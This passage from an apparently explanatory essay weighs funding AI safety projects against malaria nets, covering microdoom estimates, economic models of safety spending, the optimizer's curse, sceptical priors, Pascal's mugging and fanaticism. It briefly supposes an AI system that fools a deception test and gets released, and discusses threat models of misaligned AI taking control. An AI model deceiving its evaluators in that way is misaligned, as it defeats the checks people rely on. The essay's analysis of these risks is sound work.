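The deception test's estimated chance of making the difference, one in 100,000, is about 450 times the break-even probability. If any two of the five factors in that estimate are each ten times lower, the chance falls to one in 10 million, and the test still beats the nets. If three are ten times lower, it falls to one in 100 million, and the nets are better. A sceptic who favours the nets must therefore show that the estimate is several hundred times too high. An error that large is possible, because the estimate is a chain of guesses and long-shot estimates tend to be too optimistic, whereas many good studies support the estimate for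 nets.

Counting lives also leaves out how long people would have lived. Malaria mostly kills children under five, whereas a global catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If a rescued child has 60 years ahead and the average person alive has 40, counting years of life raises the break-even probability to about one in 30 million. More importantly, nets may not be the funder's best alternative. If another AI safety project costs the same and averts ten times as many microdooms, the funder should choose that one, even though both do more good than the nets.

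### Counting future generations

If the funder also counts 100 billion people in future generations, the break-even probability for a $1 million project falls to about one in 600 million. One reader of the microdoom post used an estimate that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the Milky Way, which makes a microdoom worth 10³⁰ lives. That lowers the break-even probability to about one in 5 × 10³³. Nobody can judge whether a real project has a better chance than that, so the comparison no longer helps the funder decide.

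The higher values also depend on humanity surviving long after the project has had its effect. Suppose a project lowers the probability of catastrophe this decade by one in a million. If the danger then ends for good, the project has averted one microdoom. If humanity has a 90% chance of destroying itself later anyway, the project has averted only a tenth of a microdoom, because nine times out of ten it postpones the catastrophe rather than preventing it. As its supporters say, the unit lets people compare projects without agreeing on how many people will live in the future, but, as another reader of the post observed, they still have to agree on how long the danger will last.

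Counting future generations matters less when all the options aim to prevent extinction by the same route, because it multiplies the value of each option by about the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters much more when a funder compares preventing extinction with providing malaria nets, or with preventing a disaster from which humanity would recover.

### How much society should spend

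Economists have asked how much society should pay to reduce the risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

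In Jones's model, a typical American spends part of their income on safety each year for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. Without spending, the risk is 1%. Unlimited spending could halve it, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The American cares only about their own remaining life. With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the amount to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

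The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the model's own inputs. Spending that share of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' consumption. Jones values the life that remains after those ten years at roughly 120 years' consumption, so removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about 0.4 years' consumption, a quarter of the cost. His equations, which the simulations also use, appear to count ten years of safety work but only one year of its cost. If the cost counts every year, the best amount to spend under his main assumptions is zero. If the risk is also raised from 1% to 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The case for very large spending may be sound at the level of risk that many AI researchers report, but it doesn't hold at the 1% that Jones chose as a cautious starting point.

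Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider not building it. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares a future of rapid growth under well-aligned AI with several futures in which misaligned AI takes control and humanity dies out, immediately or later. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even if the risk were low. If no amount of spending could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

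The preference for not building depends on how much good extra wealth can do. Suppose life today has a value of 80 and no amount of wealth could raise it above 100. Even if AI brought unlimited wealth, the planner would accept at most a 20% risk of extinction, because an 80% chance of 100 is worth the same as 80 for certain. If the value of life could rise without limit, a large enough gain could make up for a much higher risk. Growiec and Prettner find that removing the limit can reverse the planner's preference for not building, but that the planner would still pay a lot to make the technology safer.

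Neither model shows that a particular project is worth funding. Jones assumes how much risk a given amount of money removes, and a project may remove much more than that or none. If a $10 billion programme lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, each $1 million would avert one microdoom on average, which easily justifies the programme by the standard of malaria nets. But the programme could consist of 10,000 projects costing $1 million each, of which 1,000 avert ten microdooms each and 9,000 avert none. Someone proposing one of the 9,000 could still truthfully cite the case for the whole programme.

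The case for a good project also doesn't depend on the case for huge public spending. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would reduce existential risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which works out to roughly $12 billion per microdoom. A $1 million project with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference averts a microdoom for $1 million. If the one-in-a-million estimate is even roughly right, the project is an excellent investment whether or not the country should devote a tenth of its income to AI safety.

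A government may also set a lower bar than a donor. If it values each of roughly 340 million American lives at $10 million and ignores everyone else, a $1 million project breaks even with about a one in 3.4 billion chance of saving them all. The donor's bar is about 75 times higher because nets save lives so cheaply. A project can therefore be worth public money and still be a poor choice for a donor.

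### Short timelines

How soon very powerful AI arrives affects the third factor in the chain, the chance that a project meets its aim in time. Growiec and Prettner argue that people must solve alignment before such a system takes control, because they won't get a second try. The forecasts they list for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans range from 2027 to 2047. The 2047 date comes from the survey that Jones cites for the level of risk.

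A date near the start of that range would leave very little time. Suppose AI this capable has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If its arrival is the deadline, a project due to finish at the end of 2027 has a 35–65% chance of being in time, however good the research is.

The longer a project takes, the more likely the deadline is to arrive before it finishes. Suppose a team can choose between a quick version of the deception test, which takes a year and has a 1% chance of working, and the original version, which takes five years and has a 4% chance. The table gives each version's chance of working before the deadline, assuming for simplicity that the chance of the deadline arriving is the same every year.

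| Forecast | One-year version | Five-year version |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance by 2047 | 0.97% | 3.4% |
| 35% chance before 2028 | 0.65% | 0.46% |
| 65% chance before 2028 | 0.35% | 0.02% |

On the long forecast, the five-year version is more than three times as likely to succeed as the quick version, but on both short forecasts the quick version is the better choice. The last row probably understates the chance that slow work succeeds. If powerful AI has not arrived by 2028, forecasters will have learned that it is harder to build than they thought, and they should lower the chance they assign to its arrival in each later year. Even without that correction, and with the other four factors unchanged, the five-year version in the last row has about a one-in-10-million chance of making the difference, which is still above the break-even probability for malaria nets.

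The other factors may change. With less time, rival teams are less likely to build the test, so this team's work is more likely to be needed, but developers also have less time to adopt the test. 80,000 Hours expects AI to take over much of AI research. Safety researchers could use the same systems, so a project planned for five years might take much less.

Estimates for whole careers need the same adjustment. Wiblin's five people were to work on the problem for the rest of their careers, and the person who made the career spreadsheet gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. If the deadline is two years away, a student who needs two years of training to start research will contribute nothing by then, however many microdooms a full career would avert.

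## Why estimates for long shots mislead

Someone who estimates a project's chances by multiplying guesses may end up too high or too low. These errors don't cancel out over many grants, because a funder backs the projects with the highest estimates, and an estimate is more likely to be among the highest if it is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) shows that choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to mean choosing one that has been overestimated. In their simplest example, a decision-maker compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 1 in either direction. The highest of the three estimates, which the decision-maker picks, averages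 0.85. With ten such options, it averages 1.54.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce this example and prove the general result. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are right on average. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and usually more.

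The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that the simulation behind that figure contained an error.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, but doesn't make the choice itself bad. If the estimates are all equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best. But a funder who compares well-studied projects with speculative ones can easily choose badly. Suppose ten well-studied projects would each save 120 lives, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. Ten speculative projects would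 each save 100 lives, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 40. The highest estimate for a well-studied project will average about 135, and the highest for a speculative one about 162. The funder will usually pick a speculative project, expecting it to save about 160 lives when it will actually save 100.

Errors in long-shot estimates are better measured in multiples. Suppose ten projects have the same chance of making the difference, and estimates of that chance are typically ten times too high or too low. The highest estimate will be about 35 times too high. If the typical error is a factor of 100, the highest estimate will be about 1,200 times too high. The estimate for the deception test was about 450 times what the test needed to match malaria nets, so a 1,200-fold overestimate would more than erase its advantage.

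Nobody knows how large the typical error is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, models the risk of catastrophe as a hazard, the chance each month that it happens if it hasn't already. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. Safety research that halved the hazard would cut this to about 6%, but according to the paper, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

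Some errors don't change a ranking. Smith and Winkler point out that the optimizer's curse shrinks when the estimates share a source of error. If a funder assumes a 10% baseline risk for every AI safety project and the true figure is 1%, all the estimates are ten times too high, and the projects stay in the same order. But a comparison between those projects and malaria nets would be wrong by a factor of ten.

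### Karnofsky's sceptical prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, what the decision-maker would have expected before seeing the analysis. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made a similar case for charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met many people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough to make them so. He objected that these people gave a rough guess as much weight as a well-supported figure.

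Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky found a formula that accounts for the number of reviews on BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with two five-star reviews would score 3.88, and a beer with 100 of them would score 4.88.

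A charity has no comparable number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the standard deviation of the error to show how much an estimate deserves to count. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions,

adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e that of the error. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to the estimate divided by 1 + e². The table applies it to an estimate of 100.

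| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

Karnofsky used the same formula to answer Pascal's mugging. He supposed that the error grows with the claim, so that a claim of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), so the offer is worth less as the mugger promises more, falling from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to 0.01 for a claim of 100. People who try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that a calculation is worthless would still value a claim of 100 million at 10,000, whereas the formula values it at one 100-millionth.

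Independent evidence can make a high estimate more credible. If 100 unrelated analyses each give an estimate of 100 with an error of 10, the error of their average is only 1, and the adjusted value rises from about 1 to 50. Karnofsky therefore gave much more weight to conclusions that several unrelated analyses supported.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that people should adjust their estimates, but thought Karnofsky had conflated how to calculate expected value with whether to maximize it, and that his argument addressed only the first question. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that the practical objection was still very general. He argued that expected value might be the right goal, but that explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. Karnofsky preferred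 to state his intuitions openly, since he doubted that anyone could put a reliable prior for charities into a formula.

### How much the prior rules out

The difficulty of choosing a prior is also the argument's main weakness. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply that MIRI funded, Steven Kaas accepted that noisy estimates need adjusting but criticized the prior in Karnofsky's examples.

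Kaas begins with a case in which Karnofsky is right. A donor is considering a donation to a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". The donor thinks the donation has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. The outcome worth 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the outcome worth 100 contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. The donor then orders an analysis that has a 50% chance of finding the right answer and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. The analysis returns 100. That result is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1, so the ratio becomes 50 to 4. The expected value of the donation rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

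The result is very different if the donor starts with a 1% chance that the donation is worth 100 and a 49% chance that it is worth nothing. The same analysis then raises the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4, nearly all of it from the extreme outcome. Whether the donor should take the high estimate seriously depends on how likely extreme values were to begin with.

A normal prior makes huge benefits almost impossible. In the table above, a true value near 100 starts out more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than one near 0. Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if the huge benefit is real and is a fair coin if it isn't. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, but someone with this prior would need more than 7,000.

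A normal prior would also have made bad predictions. Kaas cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity less than a one-in-100-billion chance of being seven standard deviations better than the median. Shulman argued that this leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then tracking dangerous asteroids did an immense amount of good. Since a normal prior rules out any charity doing that much good, it implies that humanity has no such chance.

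Other priors require much less evidence. Kaas considers one in which a charity has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least 100,000. The larger claim promises 100 times as many lives saved but starts out 1,000 times less likely, so it needs about ten times as much evidence as the smaller one to be equally worth backing. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. It does under this prior, yet good evidence can still offset the difference. If the probability fell more slowly than the impact rose, the largest claims would always dominate, and the donor would again be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

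Under a moderately sceptical prior, whether the deception test is a better use of money than the nets can depend on how inaccurate its estimate is likely to be. Suppose a funder thinks a typical $1 million project has a one-in-10-billion chance of making the difference, and that projects usually vary around this by a factor of ten. The estimate for the test is one in 100,000. If the estimate is also typically off by a factor of ten, the adjusted chance is about one in 8 million, and the test still has about five times the expected value of the nets. If it is typically off by a factor of 100, the adjusted chance is about one in 120 million, and the nets are better. These figures use normal distributions for the logarithm of the chance and average over the remaining uncertainty.

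A funder can also be too sceptical by counting the prior twice. If an estimator has already lowered their numbers because most projects like this fail, the estimate includes a prior, and the funder should adjust it only as far as their own prior differs. Kaas accepted, however, that organizations probably overestimate their own effectiveness, a bias that averaging would not remove. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had discussed these questions with Karnofsky, pointed out that Karnofsky had never claimed to show that work on existential risk was a poor cause. GiveWell was investigating such work as a priority at the time.

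### Scepticism that goes too far

Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) warns against setting probabilities too low. It retells a story about Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, but Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means they may die of it.

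Yudkowsky concludes that Fermi's ten per cent was too low, rather than that people should multiply small probabilities by large stakes. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but nobody would have expected a demonstration by then even if one was possible, and the physics of the day gave no reason to think it unlikely. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent, or one in 10,000, to avoid having to act.

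Yudkowsky lists some easy ways to lower a probability estimate. A sceptic can name many conditions that must all hold without naming the different ways a project could succeed, or can put an idea into a discouraging category, such as "people who think the fate of the world depends on them". People who refuse to act on tiny probabilities should be especially careful not to arrive at them in these ways, because they will then ignore real dangers.

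His complaint about long lists of conditions applies to the factor-by-factor estimate of the deception test. That estimate counted only one route to success, in which developers use the test and fix the system that matters. The test might also persuade a government to delay a dangerous release. If four other routes each had the same one-in-100,000 chance, the total chance of success would be about one in 20,000.

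One story about a scientist who was too sceptical can't show how often scepticism is wrong, since people remember Szilard because he was right. Karnofsky thought that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of those actions had worked out. Yudkowsky answers that Szilard and Rabi could see the physical reasons in advance. A funder can likewise ask why a project should work, and judge the reasons before deciding which past cases to compare it with.

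The blogger Scott Alexander criticized made-up small numbers in two posts in August 2015. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, he replied to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written that a $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk from AI by a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ or about 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander said nobody should ever use the second number. He imagined a researcher who is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all in a single second, just after a tied election and a second consecutive lottery win. Multiplying the probabilities gave 10⁻⁶⁵, which makes this series of events ten times more likely than Matthews's second number.

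*On Overconfidence* makes the same case against estimates of one in a million. Alexander cites experiments in which people answered true-or-false questions and rated their confidence. Those who claimed a 1% chance of being wrong were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claimed a one-in-a-million chance were wrong about 5% of the time. He was replying to a reader who gave human-level AI at most about a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. To justify that confidence, Alexander said, the reader would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and get no more than one wrong. Eleven years later, many forecasters expect such AI within a couple of decades or less.

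Alexander allows an exception for people who have a good model. Anyone who knows roughly how many lottery tickets there are can safely say that a particular ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning. But they must also be confident in the model itself. He mentions an investment bank that put the chance of its trading strategy missing its targets in any year at one in 10¹³⁵. The strategy missed them the next year, during the financial crisis.

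His argument works best against people who dismiss the danger from AI altogether. It applies less well to a single project, whose chance of making the difference may be tiny only because many others contribute to the same effort. Such an estimate is more like the odds of winning a lottery than a prediction about the next century. But a funder who reaches a tiny figure by judging a whole field almost certainly worthless is claiming a confidence that is rarely justified.

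### Projects that do harm

These adjustments still leave out the chance that a project will cause a catastrophe, which a funder has to subtract from the chance that it will make the difference. Multiplying guesses can't capture this because the product is never negative, even when the guesses are very pessimistic.

Suppose the deception test has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, by exposing a dangerous system that developers would otherwise have released. It also has a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, for example if a system fools the test and developers release it when they would otherwise have held it back. The net effect is a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation. But if the chance of causing a catastrophe is really four in a million, the test adds 8,200 deaths in expectation. If that chance is two in a million but the chance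 of averting a catastrophe is only 1.5 in a million, the test adds 4,100.

Estimating a project's benefit and harm to within a factor of two is very good by the usual standards for long shots, but it may still not show whether the project does more good than harm. If the estimates show a net benefit and are right on average, the project still saves lives in expectation, so this uncertainty alone isn't a reason to reject it. But the estimates may understate the harm, because the people proposing a project have thought hardest about how it would help, while the harm often depends on how other people react. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because a funder who picks the project with the highest estimated net benefit will tend to pick one whose dangers they have underestimated.

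### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), argue that safety work in general may do more harm than good. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give her the chalk, because it would let her climb higher before she falls, and she would break her neck instead of a few bones.

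Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point. As an example, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

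It follows that we shouldn't do the safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage requires no precision. Even if AI itself helped with safety, a brief period in which the danger outpaced safety could be enough for disaster. These points make failure more likely but not certain. In a related debate, Rory Svarc of Arb Research argues that Cappelen and other co-authors haven't shown that very powerful AI systems would come into destructive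 conflict with humanity. In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defended several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in aligning such systems.

Another reply is to prepare for failures and limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think damage from powerful AI would be very hard to contain or undo. They also worry that such measures could delay some failures until AI is more dangerous. They concede that some measures, like handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them, and could be a good idea even if they let the climber get higher.

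The most important objection is that later failures matter as well as the first. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack worse, because the town is now hit first, but you should obviously save it anyway. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe may not be inevitable in this way, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions against larger ones. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could bring the final catastrophe sooner.

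Their conclusion therefore depends on how people would respond to an early failure. Suppose that without safety work, an early failure kills a million people. Governments then have a 10% chance of banning advanced AI for good, and if they don't, a later system kills everyone. Safety work prevents the early failure, but later systems then have only a 5% chance of being safe. In this case the work does harm, because it raises the chance of extinction from 90% to 95%. If the chance of a lasting ban is only 1%, the work does good, because it lowers the chance of extinction from 99% to 95%. The million deaths in the early failure barely affect the comparison.

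An early disaster might not produce a lasting ban. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world respond sensibly, and suggests that the response might be as poor as the one to Covid-19. Cappelen and colleagues themselves think it somewhat naive to expect even a severe first failure to end AI development forever. If they are right, a milder failure seems even less likely to do so.

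In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether its argument was circular. Another said that developers were rushing ahead without any promising way to align their systems. If developers will go ahead with or without safety research, withholding that research may not keep AI from becoming more powerful. A third reader said that the paper left out the main proposal of people like Yudkowsky, which is to stop building more powerful AI. MIRI campaigns for such a halt, and Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that their argument might support. Their argument is strongest against research that makes AI reliable enough to sell but does little to prevent a final catastrophe, because developers can use it to build more powerful systems sooner.

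## Tiny chances of enormous gains

Even if a funder's estimates are accurate, maximizing expected value may be a mistake when the chance of success is extremely small. A funder who follows this rule will accept half the chance of success whenever the value of the prize more than doubles, and will keep making that trade until success is almost impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether the funder should stop at some point and, if so, where.

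### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

Even if bigger threats are less likely to be true, Yudkowsky worries that their probability may not fall fast enough to offset the larger stakes. Formal versions of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely, measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra binary digit halves the probability. But a program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3 people almost as briefly as it can specify ten. If the threat made the program 1,000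 binary digits longer, its probability would fall by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, while the number of lives at stake would rise by a vastly larger factor.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes a passage in which the money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore be a fair trade for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal admits he can find no flaw in the mathematics.

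Pascal may have been wrong to assign the same probability to every promise the mugger could make. Under Karnofsky's formula, larger promises are so much less credible that their expected value is lower, so Pascal could have refused to hand over his wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour makes this reply harder to use by taking the stakes from research on existential risk instead of from a promise.

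In Balfour's dialogue, a stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. But papers the stranger hands him suggest that Earth could support about a billion people at a time for another billion years, or ten quadrillion lives in all. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

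Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway. That lowers the expected gain to 0.1 lives, or 2,000 days of life at 20,000 days per life, for the price of a drink. (The mugger says 200, apparently by mistake.) Spending the $5 or so on malaria nets would save only about a thousandth of a life, so Pascal should prefer the nets only if his estimate of one in a quadrillion is at least 100 times too high. It could easily be, since he made it up on the spot, but that would be an error in his estimate rather than in the rule of maximizing expected value.

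The mugger warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop would take him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched danger in going to the other shop, whose bright orange branding might provoke a future leader into a rash decision. Equal dangers would cancel out, as they did for the politician who wanted everyone to stamp their left foot. The mugger answers that two invented dangers are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even a tiny difference can outweigh Pascal's ordinary reasons once he multiplies it by ten quadrillion lives.

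Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), one of the papers the mugger hands over, makes a similar calculation in earnest. Bostrom considers an estimate that a technologically advanced civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even a 1% chance that this estimate is right adds 10⁵⁰ lives to the expected size of the future. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one in 10²⁰ is then worth 10³⁰ lives, about 10²⁰ times the number of people alive today.

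A calculation by Bostrom implies that reducing the risk by one in 10²⁴ is better than saving 100,000 people directly. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell finds this conclusion troubling, because anyone who acted on it would almost certainly be letting 100,000 people die for nothing.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty isn't unique to expected value. In their story, you are on your deathbed when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. If you accept, he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

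| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | About 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, because it offers ten times as much happy life for a tiny extra risk. But if you accept all 50,000, you give up a certain year and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must accept at least one of three unattractive views:

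- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness, is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. This has to hold however tiny the chance is.
- Timidity is the view that a slight drop in the probability of a payoff sometimes cannot be made up by any increase in its size. This has to hold however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity is the view that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

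The proof follows the devil's method:

1. Start with any payoff for certain, and choose any final probability above zero, however small.
2. Choose a series of probabilities that leads down from certainty to the final one, each only slightly lower than the one before. A finite number of steps is always enough.
3. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff makes up for the drop at each step, so each gamble in the series is better than the one before.
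4. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first. A tiny chance of some huge payoff is then better than the original payoff for certain. Since the original payoff and the final probability could have been anything, the theory is fanatical.

A single slight step is enough to cross a probability threshold, because a probability just above it is very close to one just below it. Ever-smaller steps that approach the threshold without reaching it don't change this.

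Expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a prize beats a sure payoff whenever the prize is worth more than a million times as much, and if every life counts equally, saving enough lives will always be worth that much. Moderate caution doesn't avoid this. The funder whose utility was the square root of the number of lives saved preferred the modest project to the long shot, but would still pass up saving 100 people for certain in return for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 100 trillion.

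A utility function with an upper limit avoids fanaticism but leads to timidity, because near the limit no increase in the payoff adds much utility. Risk-weighted theories need the same kind of limit to avoid fanaticism, and rules that ignore small probabilities also lead to timidity near their threshold.

A well-known objection to non-transitivity is that a person who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, could pay a small fee for every trade and end up back with the first ticket. Beckstead and Thomas aren't drawn to this option, though they think it fair for a reader to take it more seriously after seeing the problems with the other two.

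### The costs of timidity

Rejecting one of the devil's offers may seem reasonable, since a slight drop in the chance of something wonderful is a real loss. Beckstead and Thomas respond with a raffle that has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine would save 10,000, but it has a 1% chance of developing a fault that reduces the number to 999. The next model saves 100,000, or 998 if it has the fault. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it has the fault.

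The chance of saving anyone has now dropped from 10% to 9.9%. A theory that is timid about that drop implies that at least one of the changes is not an improvement, even though each change loses only one life in the unlikely event of a fault and otherwise saves ten times as many people.

An upper limit on value also leads to extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the limit. Then a coin toss between ten billion happy years and an hour of misery can be better than a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. The extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years because those years add almost no value.

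*In Defense of Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), concludes from problems like these that we should accept fanaticism. Wilkinson grants that this is counterintuitive, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one-in-100 chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million. These studies show that people neglect small probabilities that plainly matter, but they are weaker evidence that people are wrong to neglect a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

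One of Wilkinson's arguments relies on scale independence, the condition that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Suppose a funder thinks that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, but that a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion is better than saving one person for certain. If scale independence holds, the second comparison should stay the same when its payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion should be better than saving 1,000 people for certain, which contradicts the funder's first judgment.

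To be consistent without becoming fanatical, the funder would have to say that no prize at one-in-a-million odds is better than even the most trivial sure gain. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. Otherwise, a series of trades like the devil's would lead the funder from certainty down to one-in-a-million odds. A tiny difference in probability would then matter more than any number of lives.

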